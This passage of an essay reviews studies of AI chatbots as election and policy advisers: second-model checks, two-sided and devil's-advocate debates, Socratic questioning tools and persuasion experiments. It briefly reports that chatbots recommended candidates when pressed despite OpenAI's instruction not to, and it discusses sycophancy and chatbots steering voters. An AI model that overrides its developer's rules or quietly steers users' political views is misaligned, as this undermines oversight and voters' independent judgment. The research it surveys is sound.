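An app could end each election answer by suggesting that the user ask a second model. This would be easy to add, and the audits suggest that it would work better for facts than for recommendations. If two chatbots list different candidates, the voter knows to look up the official list. If they recommend different parties, the voter has no official list to settle the matter, and if they agree, both may be wrong. None of these audits followed voters who consulted a second model. A different kind of source would probably share fewer of the first model's errors, and Simon wants chatbots to send users to official election sites or trusted VAAs. Google gave a weaker form of this advice in response to the BBC's findings, when it told people to double-check Gemini's answers.

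Default rotation would assign each user, or each question, to a model at random. This spreads voters across models without relying on them to make the effort, but it also sends people to bad models. A Scottish voter rotated among the four services in Robinson's account would have received errors in about a third of answers, compared with 9 percent if they had used only Grok.

The electorate could still gain from rotation. In the earlier example, 30 percent of voters follow an adviser. If the adviser's verdicts had the error rates found for Grok and ChatGPT, the majority would be right 91 percent of the time when all the followers used the better model. Dividing them equally between the two models would raise that to more than 95 percent if the models err independently, because both would then be wrong on only about 4 percent of questions. The followers themselves would be right much less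 often than if they all used the better model. The electorate's gain disappears if the weaker model fails wherever the better one does. Rotation would also preserve any political lean that the models share, and it would change little if they influence people in similar ways, as the six models in DeliberationBench did.

Public or party-run models would put someone other than an AI company in charge, but they would add real variety only if their builders used different data or a different base model. Keus.nl shows how easily a new voting aid can be built on an existing model, and the Dutch minister told parliament that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. The minister is examining whether the government should help safeguard AI voting aids, a more modest step than building one. The slant of party-run chatbots would at least be obvious, but the biggest parties could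 afford to reach the most voters.

Governments and companies have also tried to stop chatbots from giving voting advice. Tech Policy Press reports that Brazil's electoral court banned such advice in March 2026, and criticises the ban for depriving less informed voters of help that chatbots could offer. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when asked, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended candidates when pressed.

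Tech Policy Press prefers independent audits, which have already had some effect in the Netherlands, where the news covered the data protection authority's findings before the vote. To help people choose a second model, auditors would need to publish which questions each pair of models both got wrong and which parties both left out, as well as each model's error rate.

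## Experiments with balanced answers and the strongest opposing case

One model can argue any side of the rent cap, so a voter does not need a second model to hear an opposing view. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that, and that they should hear the other side in its most persuasive form from someone who believes it. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues summarise his reasons in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026). The opposing view may be right or contain part of the truth, and even if it is entirely wrong, answering it helps people understand why they hold their own.

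Researchers have tried this with AI in three ways. Suppose a voter supports the rent cap. A chatbot can give a two-sided answer, with the best arguments for and against the cap. It can argue only against the cap and keep replying to the voter's objections, which is closest to what Mill wanted. Or the voter can argue against the cap, which requires working out why a reasonable person would oppose it.

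### Two-sided answers compared with one-sided ones

Few experiments have randomly assigned people to two-sided or one-sided AI answers, and most of those are small or about questions of fact. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a policy dispute. In that study, 83 students spent about five minutes discussing whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot met each argument a student made with a point for and a point against, one always disagreed, and one always agreed. All three used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

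Afterwards, 31 percent of students with the balanced chatbot had changed their answer, compared with 59 percent of those with the opposing chatbot and 33 percent of those with the agreeing one. The difference between the balanced and opposing chatbots was statistically significant. Song and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the opposing and agreeing chatbots differed significantly. Their counts (16 of 27 students against 9 of 27) give a p-value of about 0.06.

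Oddly, a third of students changed their answer after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them. Some may have talked themselves out of a position they had picked casually. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the change in the other groups happened the same way.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers, so the researchers could check whether people changed their minds for the better. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent when people heard both sides, but fell from 61 to 60 percent when they heard one. Among people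 with mainstream views who started with the right answer, about 13 percent abandoned it after hearing both sides, compared with 36 percent after hearing one.

The single adviser was wrong half the time, so the two-sided debate was compared with a weak alternative. If people reacted to each argument as they did in this experiment, a single adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have left them more accurate than the debate did. Two-sided answers may therefore be most valuable as protection against a bad adviser.

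In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a better adviser, an OpenAI model that was right on three of four difficult questions. They gave 192 people these questions, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question the model. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and they moved less toward the model's own answer than the others did. Based on the average shift in each group, someone who began undecided would have ended up 74 percent sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83 percent without them.

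Reading both arguments therefore reduced deference, but it did not clearly improve accuracy. People who read them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. In an exploratory analysis, the readers did better than the other group on the questions the model got wrong. However, their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well than the other group's.

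### Arguing with a chatbot, and arguing the other side

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared hearing an opposing case with having to make one. Of the 527 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, 58 wrote an essay alone and 469 argued with GPT-5.1 for about 16 minutes. The issues included postal voting, unions, and oil and gas drilling.

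Half of the participants with a chatbot defended their own view while the chatbot attacked it. The other half argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The chatbot either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. Some participants could earn a small bonus for arguing well.

People who defended their own view softened more toward their opponents than people who played devil's advocate, by 0.21 standard deviations, and their stance moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side. Both effects are small. The researchers had expected playing devil's advocate to work better, as it had in classroom debates. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further than those who defended it in an essay.

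This is weak evidence against arguing the other side, because the devil's advocates also faced an eloquent chatbot defending what they already believed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this discouraged them from reconsidering. People who argued against their own view in an essay, with no chatbot to contradict them, reported understanding the other side 0.53 standard deviations better than the devil's advocates did. A voter who wants to practise opposing the rent cap might do better with a chatbot that helps build the case against it.

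Whether the chatbot debated or discussed made no significant difference for people defending their own view, but devil's advocates softened toward their opponents by 0.26 standard deviations more in a discussion than in a debate.

The experiment provides less evidence about reflection, which matters more for independent judgment. Participants rated how critically they had reflected, but Zhu and colleagues' main results compare these ratings only between people who were offered the bonus and people who weren't. Among those in debates, the offer raised the ratings by 0.70 standard deviations. It remains unclear whether people reflect more when they hear the opposing case or when they make it themselves.

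Two weeks later, 350 participants returned for a second session. Those who had defended their own view no longer felt warmer toward their opponents. However, the questions now concerned a different issue, so their warmth toward opponents on the original issue may have lasted. The devil's advocates had become slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives in general. Zhu and colleagues treat this delayed gain as exploratory, and it needs testing in a larger trial.

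### A chatbot that breaks partisan expectations

Voters often judge an argument by the party it seems to come from. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) independently varied a chatbot's party and opinion. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and write down their position. Each participant then had a short conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

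Participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party from 0 to 100, and the main outcome was the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other. This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Relative to the comparison group, it fell by 5.3 points among people who met an agreeing opponent, mostly because they warmed to the other party. It fell by 3.1 points among those who met a disagreeing ally, mostly because they cooled toward their own party. A disagreeing opponent reduced the gap by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

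None of these conversations measurably changed people's own positions on the issue. In a follow-up survey at least a month later, which 82 percent of participants answered, almost all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their position.

A Democrat who hears a fellow Democrat object to the rent cap may realise that party loyalty does not settle the question. That could reduce deference to the party, but the experiment did not test whether people then weighed the arguments for themselves. The decline in polarization is weak evidence that they did, since a voter can like their own party less without thinking harder about a ballot measure. People were less satisfied with all three alternatives than with the agreeing ally, and least satisfied with the disagreeing one.

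### Persuasion toward the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had a chatbot argue for a specific position. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated their support for aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter excluded people who chose 4, which meant keeping aid at its current level. A GPT-4o chatbot then tried to persuade half of the participants to choose 4, using fact-checked arguments suited to their starting position.

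These people ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group did. Most people in both groups did not change their answer. About a month later, 70 percent of the participants completed a survey disguised as an unrelated study, and the effect was still statistically significant.

Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion. The experiment therefore compares a persuasive chatbot with a validating one. The validating chatbot probably did not cause most of the difference between the groups, since the gap between liberals and conservatives stayed the same among people who used it and fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points among those who used the persuasive one. But an ordinary conversation about Ukraine might have changed people's views somewhat too.

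The second experiment, on immigration, had three groups of about 280 people each. One group talked to a persuasive chatbot, another talked to a person who could earn a dollar for persuading them, and the third read something close to a balanced survey of the arguments, a page with five for immigration and five against. The page moved people toward the midpoint about as much as the chatbot or the human persuaders did, with no significant differences between the three. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but learning something new and trusting the source predicted whether they changed their minds, and enjoyment did not.

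This experiment had no untreated group. Walter again left out everyone who began at the midpoint, so a careless second answer was likely to be closer to the midpoint than the first, and some of the apparent moderation may not be real. The comparison between the three groups is more reliable, and it suggests that a well-chosen list of arguments can influence people as much as a chatbot meant to do so.

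A company that directs its users toward the middle is still steering them, because the midpoint is also a political position. Keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level is a policy with supporters and critics. A 6 percent rent cap would be too, if the alternatives were a 3 percent cap and no cap.

### The CONSIDER prototype

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object to moderation as a goal. They point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, but may also be tired of the conversation or deferring to a partner that sounds authoritative. On some moral disputes, they add, there is no principled middle position to move to. Their own prototype, CONSIDER, is meant to help people clarify their values, whether or not they change their minds. It uses Meta's Llama 3 model and has five stages:

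1. The user picks a divisive topic, such as abortion or immigration, and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. The chatbot asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can correct.
3. A separate copy of the model uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments it will not give up, and its main reason for rejecting the user's view.
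4. Another copy argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to establish whether the disagreement is about facts or about which values should come first.
5. Further copies analyse the conversation. They list points of agreement and disagreement, show which moral concerns came up, and assess how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

Writing the opponent's profile before the argument begins is a sensible precaution against sycophancy. A chatbot that improvises its objections may gradually soften them to suit the user, or just state the opposite of whatever the user has just written. With a fixed profile, a supporter of the rent cap would face a consistent opponent, perhaps one who cares most about people who cannot find a home.

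Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether it helps users understand their own values or anyone else's. They warn that users may adopt the chatbot's summary of their beliefs in place of their own words, treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views. The prototype cannot look anything up, so it might fail to correct a voter who has misread the rent cap's exemptions.

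### Reflection or a new deference

Presenting the strongest opposing case is also a form of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that frontier models now outperform skilled human persuaders. In earlier experiments, chatbots that argued for a side often moved opinions by around 10 points. A supporter of the rent cap who changes sides after such a conversation may have reconsidered the issue or may have deferred to the AI.

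Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, show how hard it is to tell whether people who change their minds after reading an AI's counterargument are reflecting or deferring. They asked 130 people in Japan whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, in two versions of the trolley problem, and then showed them ChatGPT's argument against their answer. About a third reversed their judgment in each version. People who had been less confident reversed more often, which is consistent with either explanation. General trust in AI did not predict who reversed, which counts slightly against deference. But every participant read a counterargument, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answer just by thinking again.

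A useful control would be a chatbot that makes the strongest case for the user's *own* view. It would show how often people change their minds after an equally long and fluent conversation that gives them no reason to. Rahman and colleagues' single-adviser sessions include such a comparison, because the adviser's randomly assigned side sometimes matched the user's first answer.

| User's first answer | Changed it after the adviser supported it | Changed it after the adviser opposed it |
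| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 19% | 75% |
| Right | 10% | 51% |

Opposition therefore raised the rate of switching by about 56 percentage points when the opposing case was true and about 40 points when it was false. People seem to have distinguished good cases from bad ones to some extent, though with 68 participants the difference between the two figures is uncertain. The 40-point increase is more worrying, because it represents people who gave up a correct answer in response to a false case.

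An adviser that always opposes its users also shrinks the majority, even if the arguments on both sides are equally good. If 60 percent of voters support the rent cap and each opposing case converts one listener in ten, 6 percent of the electorate leaves the majority and 4 percent joins it, so support falls to 58 percent. When the majority starts out right, this makes the electorate less accurate unless true cases are sufficiently more convincing than false ones. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, true cases did not have a large enough advantage, and accuracy fell from 63 to 59 percent when the adviser opposed the user.

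For questions of value, a control that supports the user's view is not enough, because someone who hears new arguments from only one side has good reason to move toward that side, whichever it is. Researchers could instead give everyone both cases and vary the order. Suppose supporters of the rent cap end up at 60 out of 100 if the chatbot argues for the cap last and at 45 if it argues against the cap last. The order would then have a large effect on their final views. If both groups end up near 55, they may be weighing the arguments, or just choosing a position between the two sides.

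Researchers could separate those possibilities by replacing one of the arguments with a plausible but flawed version for half of the participants. People who weigh the arguments should give the flawed one less weight, while people who split the difference would reach the same position with either version. Another group could discuss the cap with an ordinary chatbot, as Hewitt and colleagues' participants discussed policy, to show how much the opposing role adds to normal use.

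### From a paid session to an election campaign

Getting people to argue with a chatbot is one of the main obstacles to the design, and paying them removes it. Zhu and colleagues offered the equivalent of $24 an hour. Even so, they discarded 27 percent of the first session's completed submissions after quality checks, and 17 percent of participants told to play devil's advocate failed to argue against their own view. A third of the participants did not return for the second session, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. During a campaign, voters can close the app as soon as it contradicts them, and those who keep reading may be those who were already open to changing their minds.

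Campaigns also last for months. A voter who hears a strong case against the rent cap in September will encounter advertisements, news stories and relatives arguing both sides before voting in November. An experiment that surveys people a month after a single conversation cannot show whether the effect would last through that exposure. It also cannot show what happens to someone who consults the same chatbot every week, who might become better at answering objections or come to rely on the chatbot to supply them.

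None of these experiments measured votes. Walter measured behaviour by recording whether people copied a message to send to their member of Congress and how much money they shared with someone who disagreed with them. Neither changed significantly, though few people used the messages.

These experiments treated each participant's opinion as a separate result. None compared users' errors across many questions, so they cannot show how often a popular chatbot's objections would lead many voters to make the same mistake.

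## Experiments with advisers that ask questions instead of giving verdicts

In Socratic mode, an adviser withholds its own verdict and asks questions that prompt the voter to reason. The voter has to come up with most of the arguments, whereas a chatbot that argues against the voter supplies them itself.

### A Socratic conversation about voter ID

Suppose a ballot measure would require photo identification at the polls, and a voter tells the adviser that they support it. The adviser first helps them state the view precisely by asking whether any photo card would do, or only a driving licence or passport. The voter thinks any government card should count. The adviser then asks for their main reason, and they answer that the law would stop fraud. To test an assumption behind that reason, the adviser asks, "What kind of fraud would a photo check catch?" The voter realises that it would catch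 someone voting under another person's name at a polling place, but not someone filling in a relative's postal ballot. Next, the adviser raises an alternative, such as a law requiring the state to send everyone a free card. Finally, it invites the voter to revise their view. They may now support the measure only if the cards are free, or support it as before with a clearer idea of what it would prevent, and either outcome is compatible with independent reasoning.

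The hard part for the software is choosing the next question. *Questions* is one attempt to make the choice systematic: *Questions* (2025) sorts Socratic questions into a taxonomy for a "reflection machine" that would question people as they make decisions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, went further and built a chatbot, LFTutor, with explicit rules for each turn. It divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects the two. In the voter ID example, the claim is that the state should require photo ID, the evidence might be a news story about someone who voted twice, and the assumption is that a photo check would have stopped that person. LFTutor then works through four steps:

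1. Check whether the user is repeating an earlier point. If so, ask for a new argument and skip the next two steps.
2. Work out what the reply lacks or requests: an explanation, evidence, a connecting assumption, or sound logic in an otherwise complete argument.
3. Choose a response in that order of priority. LFTutor explains a flaw if the user asks about it, requests missing evidence, challenges an unclear assumption, or refutes a complete but faulty argument.
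4. Have another model check that the reply follows the chosen strategy.

Shi and colleagues wrote these rules because an ordinary chatbot made a poor tutor. In conversations they simulated with GPT-4o, the tutor used the same strategy 90 percent of the time, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. In 53 percent of conversations, it never explicitly challenged the student. Newer models may do better, but a voter who just tells a chatbot to ask questions could still get a weak version of Socratic mode.

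Twenty people tried LFTutor and rated it above ordinary models, but their ratings cannot show whether they became better at spotting fallacies by themselves. LFTutor also starts from the position that the text under discussion, taken from US presidential debates, is fallacious, and Shi and colleagues count it as a fault if a tutor gives up that position during the argument. Holding a fixed position makes sense for teaching logic, but in a conversation about whether to vote for the ID law, it would amount to a hidden verdict.

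### The Socratic assistant and its rivals

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) compare a Socratic AI assistant with a machine that decides what is right and leaves people to obey. They object that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow, that its designers can make mistakes, and that a fixed set of values would block moral progress. People who hand over their moral decisions may also lose the skill of making them.

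Lara and Deckers also criticise a milder design, in which users rank their own values and the machine recommends whatever fits them. This closely resembles an adviser that fits its answers to the voter's politics. They argue that users would not need to understand how the recommendation follows from their values, so if the machine stopped working, they might decide no better than before. The design also would not encourage users to question those values.

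In the Socratic design, the user gives the first answer and decides on the final one. The system checks the first answer's factual basis, points out vague terms and logical errors, and raises objections from ethical theory and common sense. It would also warn users who were too tired or hungry to deliberate well. This assistant does much more than ask questions, since it would correct a voter who wrongly believed that the state already issued free ID cards.

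Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can improve people's morals more effectively than human teaching only if it aims to increase their capacity to decide for themselves. Koralus, with a similar concern for autonomy, argues for advisers that ask good questions. These arguments are reasons to build a Socratic adviser, but they are not evidence that people reason better after using one.

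### The Stanford experiments

In October 2025, Stanford researcher José Ramón Enríquez released *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two preregistered experiments that tested the design on political issues. The experiments had 5,000 participants and took place on deliberation.io, a platform built for public discussion of policy.

In one experiment, participants debated whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy firearms. The registered plan, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley et al., 2025), called for five groups of 300 people.

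| Group | What its members did |
| --- | --- |
| Socratic dialogue | Answered a language model's open-ended questions about their argument; the model gave no opinions or direct answers |
| Reflective writing | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI |
| Emotional regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with a model, which helped them manage those feelings |
| Grammar correction | Had a model improve their wording but not their argument |
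| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load |

Enríquez found that Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than reflective writing, emotional regulation or grammar correction did. The alternatives help to isolate the effect of the questions. If Socratic dialogue worked only because people paused, waiting should work too, and if it worked because people put their reasons into words, reflective writing should work just as well. People in the comparison groups also answered twice, so careless first answers are unlikely to explain the difference.

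The paper's abstract does not give the size of the effect, but the registered plan gives a rough sense of scale. Braley expected 1,500 participants to be enough to detect a difference of about 6 to 10 percentage points in the share of people who moved toward compromise. The registry lists a start date of February 6, 2025, almost three weeks before the registration date, so the researchers may have collected some data before they registered the plan.

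The other experiment compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. The planned sample was 4,000 participants, half in each group. After the Socratic dialogue, people with extreme positions moderated them, endorsed fewer extreme comments, and donated more across party lines. The donations matter because they cost participants money, unlike moving a slider. The effects were largest on abortion, where Democrats and Republicans initially agreed most.

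#### Who moved and why

Moderation occurred mainly among people who had low initial confidence, were easily swayed by cues from political elites, and rarely talked with members of the other party. A hopeful explanation is that people who had borrowed their opinions from a party thought about the issue properly for the first time. But people who defer easily may also have taken the chatbot's questions as hints and followed them, which would be worrying.

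Enríquez's analysis of the conversations suggests that people moderated their views because they considered more perspectives, while the quality of their arguments did not improve. This is a mixed result for independent reasoning, which includes being able to explain one's view. It also matters where the new perspectives came from. On the ID question, a voter might remember a grandmother without a driving licence, or the chatbot might ask, "What about elderly people who don't drive?" In the second case, the chatbot has chosen the consideration, and it may choose the same one for thousands of other people.

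After a month, some effects had lasted and others had not. The effects spread little to issues that people had not discussed. If the dialogue had taught people a general habit of questioning their views, they might have moderated their views on those issues too. Participants in all groups felt about equally in control. Enríquez reads this as a sign that autonomy survived, though feeling in control is weak evidence of being free from influence.

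#### Moderation and independence

On the registered plan's scale of −5 to +5, a person who moves from +5 to +2 has moderated but probably still votes yes. If everyone moderates like this, opinions move closer together but the votes stay the same.

In other cases, moderation can decide the result. Suppose 55 percent of voters support a strict photo ID law and 45 percent oppose it. After a Socratic conversation, a fifth of each group decides that they would accept an ID law only if the cards were free. The measure on the ballot doesn't offer free cards, so the supporters who moderated now vote no, the opponents who moderated still vote no, and support falls to 44 percent. If every supporter moderated this way, everyone would vote no. Questions that move everyone toward the centre can make votes more alike, and the wording of the measure determines which side gains.

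That may be a good result if free cards are the better policy. But people who examine their reasons carefully may also keep their view or end up with a more extreme one. A test of independence needs to count them as successes too.

### Intellectual humility

People are more likely to revise a view if they accept that they might be wrong. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tested whether a Socratic conversation could increase this intellectual humility, which psychologists usually regard as a stable trait. They assigned 400 people either to a conversation about humility or to an unrelated one of similar length. In the humility conversation, a chatbot explained the idea, helped people apply it to examples, and had them invent situations where it would be useful, asking questions at each stage.

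Humility, measured on a seven-point scale, rose about 0.19 points more in the humility group than in the other group, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. About 14.5 percent of the humility group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5 percent of the other group. The average difference was the same two weeks later, when about 346 people answered again. The difference did not vary detectably by party.

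The effect on humility was more durable than most of the effects on political opinions, but humility was measured only by agreement with questionnaire items. People who had just been taught in a conversation why humility is good could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for, though this is less likely to explain the result after two weeks. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the explanations, because the unrelated conversation used for comparison didn't teach humility by other means.

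More humility could even increase deference. A voter who has learned to doubt their own view of the ID law may check the evidence, or may trust the chatbot's judgment over their own. The experiment did not test how people responded to bad advice.

Hruschka and Appel (2026) studied humility in arguments about divisive issues such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One chatbot argued firmly against people's views, while another argued against them but also asked questions and showed more acceptance of different positions. People who talked to either chatbot ended up with less extreme views than people who discussed something non-political. Those who talked to the more accepting chatbot also felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them and recognised more limits to their own knowledge. So the questions were not necessary to moderate people's views. They may have contributed to humility,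 but the chatbot's acceptance could equally have done so.

### Earlier experiments on reasoning and unaided skill

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's explanation of what was wrong with a statement. Others received the explanation phrased as a question, in the style of "If one person voted twice, does it follow that fraud is common?" People who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than those who got ordinary explanations or no feedback.

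The AI still has to find the flaw before it can ask about it. A person who notices that it questions only bad arguments can treat every question as a "no" without thinking about the logic. Also asking about sound arguments would make that shortcut useless.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people decided without an AI after practising with one. The task was not political. The 628 people whose results were analysed chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with an AI adviser, then five more alone, except for one group that never had an adviser.

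The adviser always gave a verdict, so this experiment did not test Socratic mode. Some participants saw an explanation of the adviser's choice, while others saw an explanation of why that choice was better than the one most people would make, which pointed out a likely mistake. On the final tasks, participants who had seen these comparisons were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent after ordinary explanations and 32 percent without an adviser. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant.

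However, the comparison did not reduce deference during the tasks. When the adviser was wrong, people followed it 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation.

The result also complicates the rule that the user should answer first. People in another group made their own choice, and the adviser then compared that choice with its recommendation. They were right 43 percent of the time on the final tasks, not significantly more often than people who had received ordinary explanations. They also followed wrong advice about as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a critique of a person's own answer is especially persuasive. They suggest, but did not test, a version closer to Socratic mode that would point out a consideration the person may have overlooked and recommend nothing.

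### Objections and replies

#### Leading questions

Critics have long accused Socrates of steering people. Marshall (2019) describes the worry that such directive questioning will deprive people of the chance to think for themselves. One adviser could open every conversation about voter ID by asking how the voter would feel if someone else cast their ballot, while another could start by asking how a citizen without a car would get to the licensing office. Neither question gives a verdict, but the two would probably affect voters differently.

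Even a small difference could decide a vote. If 54 percent of people who are asked first about fraud end up supporting the law, compared with 46 percent of those asked first about the citizen without a car, a company that asked every voter the same question first would determine the result by its choice of question.

A developer could try to prevent steering by randomising the order of topics and publishing the full list of questions. Randomising separately for each voter would stop the order from tilting everyone in the same direction, but it would not help if the list left out the case for one side. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study of an AI system for discussing policy, used interviews to find out whether the AI had seemed to guide participants toward an interpretation. Interviews can catch clumsy steering, but people may not notice when a skilfully chosen question steers them. Comparing the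 conclusions of people who were asked different questions is a better test.

#### Missing facts

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) shows that questioning can work badly when people need information. A voter cannot work out by reflection, for example, how many eligible citizens lack photo ID. Participants in the study answered questions and could change their answers after reading an AI's response in one of several rhetorical styles. When the AI answered directly, they changed their answers 79.8 percent of the time, and 55.8 percent of those changes led to the correct answer. When it asked Socratic questions, they changed their answers 62.8 percent of the time, and only 6.7 percent of those changes led to the correct answer. When participants couldn't answer the AI's questions, they tended to keep their opinions, and they lost trust in the adviser.

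Questions may also fail to draw out any reasons. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) note that people hesitate to explain themselves on divisive issues and may answer with a label for their side. A voter who answers "because I'm a conservative" or "because I'm a progressive" may need to hear an unfamiliar argument before another question can help.

The obvious remedy is to supply facts and arguments but no verdict. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes such an assistant for students studying climate change. It asks for evidence, raises perspectives of affected groups that the student has missed, and helps compare options by stated criteria, but leaves the decision to the student. The researchers taught students to check the assistant's claims against a set of sources and recorded how often they did so. This record is more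 useful than asking students whether they felt critical, because it measures what they did.

Another approach is to encourage people to look up the facts themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared two ways of guiding people's reflection before a group discussion, a chatbot and a fixed checklist. When people asked the chatbot for information, it suggested they search for it, and more chatbot users than checklist users reported looking something up. One checklist user wrote down factual questions, never resolved them, and entered the discussion still asking what the proposed law involved.

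An adviser that supplies facts must again select which ones to include, and it may give every user the same incomplete set. Sending people to other sources makes them less dependent on that selection but takes more effort. For a ballot measure, a reasonable compromise would be to quote the relevant clause and link to the official text before asking what the voter makes of it.

#### Time

The Socratic dialogue in the Stanford experiments was short. Braley set the waiting period at two minutes because participants took that long on average to complete the dialogue or the written paragraph. At that pace, all 14 of California's 2026 propositions would take 28 minutes, a reasonable amount of time to spend on a ballot. But two minutes leaves little time to test assumptions or look anything up, and voters who dislike the effort may quit sooner. Voters could use the questions only for the few measures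 on which they are undecided or the stakes are high.

### Learning modes in commercial chatbots

Nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially when Nautilus published an interview about it, though companies had contacted Lara. In 2025 the largest AI companies introduced similar features for students. Anthropic gave Claude a learning mode, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. These modes break a problem into steps, ask the student to attempt each one, and offer hints before answers.

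None of the experiments above tested one of these products on politics. A learning mode works well for algebra partly because the problems have correct answers that the chatbot can guide the student toward. If it used the same method on the ID law, its hints would lead the voter toward whichever answer the model treated as correct. Never challenging the voter would avoid this, but the chatbot would then do little more than help them restate what they already thought. Anthropic's 2025 instructions to Claude discouraged it from pushing users to challenge their perspectives, which could have made this second problem more likely.

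Outside education, Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends that designers place questions alongside AI output to encourage critical thinking. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with actual users. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Washington, D.C. became the first US city to adopt Stanford's deliberation.io platform in 2025, and the platform offers Socratic dialogue as an optional tool.

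A simple experiment could test the commercial modes directly. Researchers could assign half of a group of voters to a chatbot's learning mode and the other half to its ordinary mode, plant the same factual error about the ID law in both, and count how many voters in each half notice it.

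## Experiments that show users disagreement, uncertainty or warnings

An adviser can try to prevent deference by giving its verdict along with some sign of how far to trust it, instead of withholding the verdict as a Socratic adviser does. Suppose a voter asks whether a rent cap covers buildings finished after 2020. A panel of models could show a count, such as four answering no and one answering yes. It could also show each model's reasons, so the voter sees that the dissenting model relied on a different clause. A single model could state that it is 70 percent confident. Or the app could warn the voter before the conversation starts that the adviser may be biased.

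Showing voters disagreement, uncertainty or warnings is meant to help them follow good advice and resist bad advice. But it can also make them more or less likely to follow all advice, without helping them tell good from bad.

### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, randomly assigned 260 Japanese-speaking online workers one, three or five AI advisers. Each worker made 50 predictions from short profiles, all on one of three nonpolitical questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a Florida defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again.

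Participants made their own prediction, read the advisers' predictions and reasons one after another, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70 percent of the cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Before any advice, participants were right 64 percent of the time.

Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. It rose from about 71 to 74 percent on the income task and from about 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

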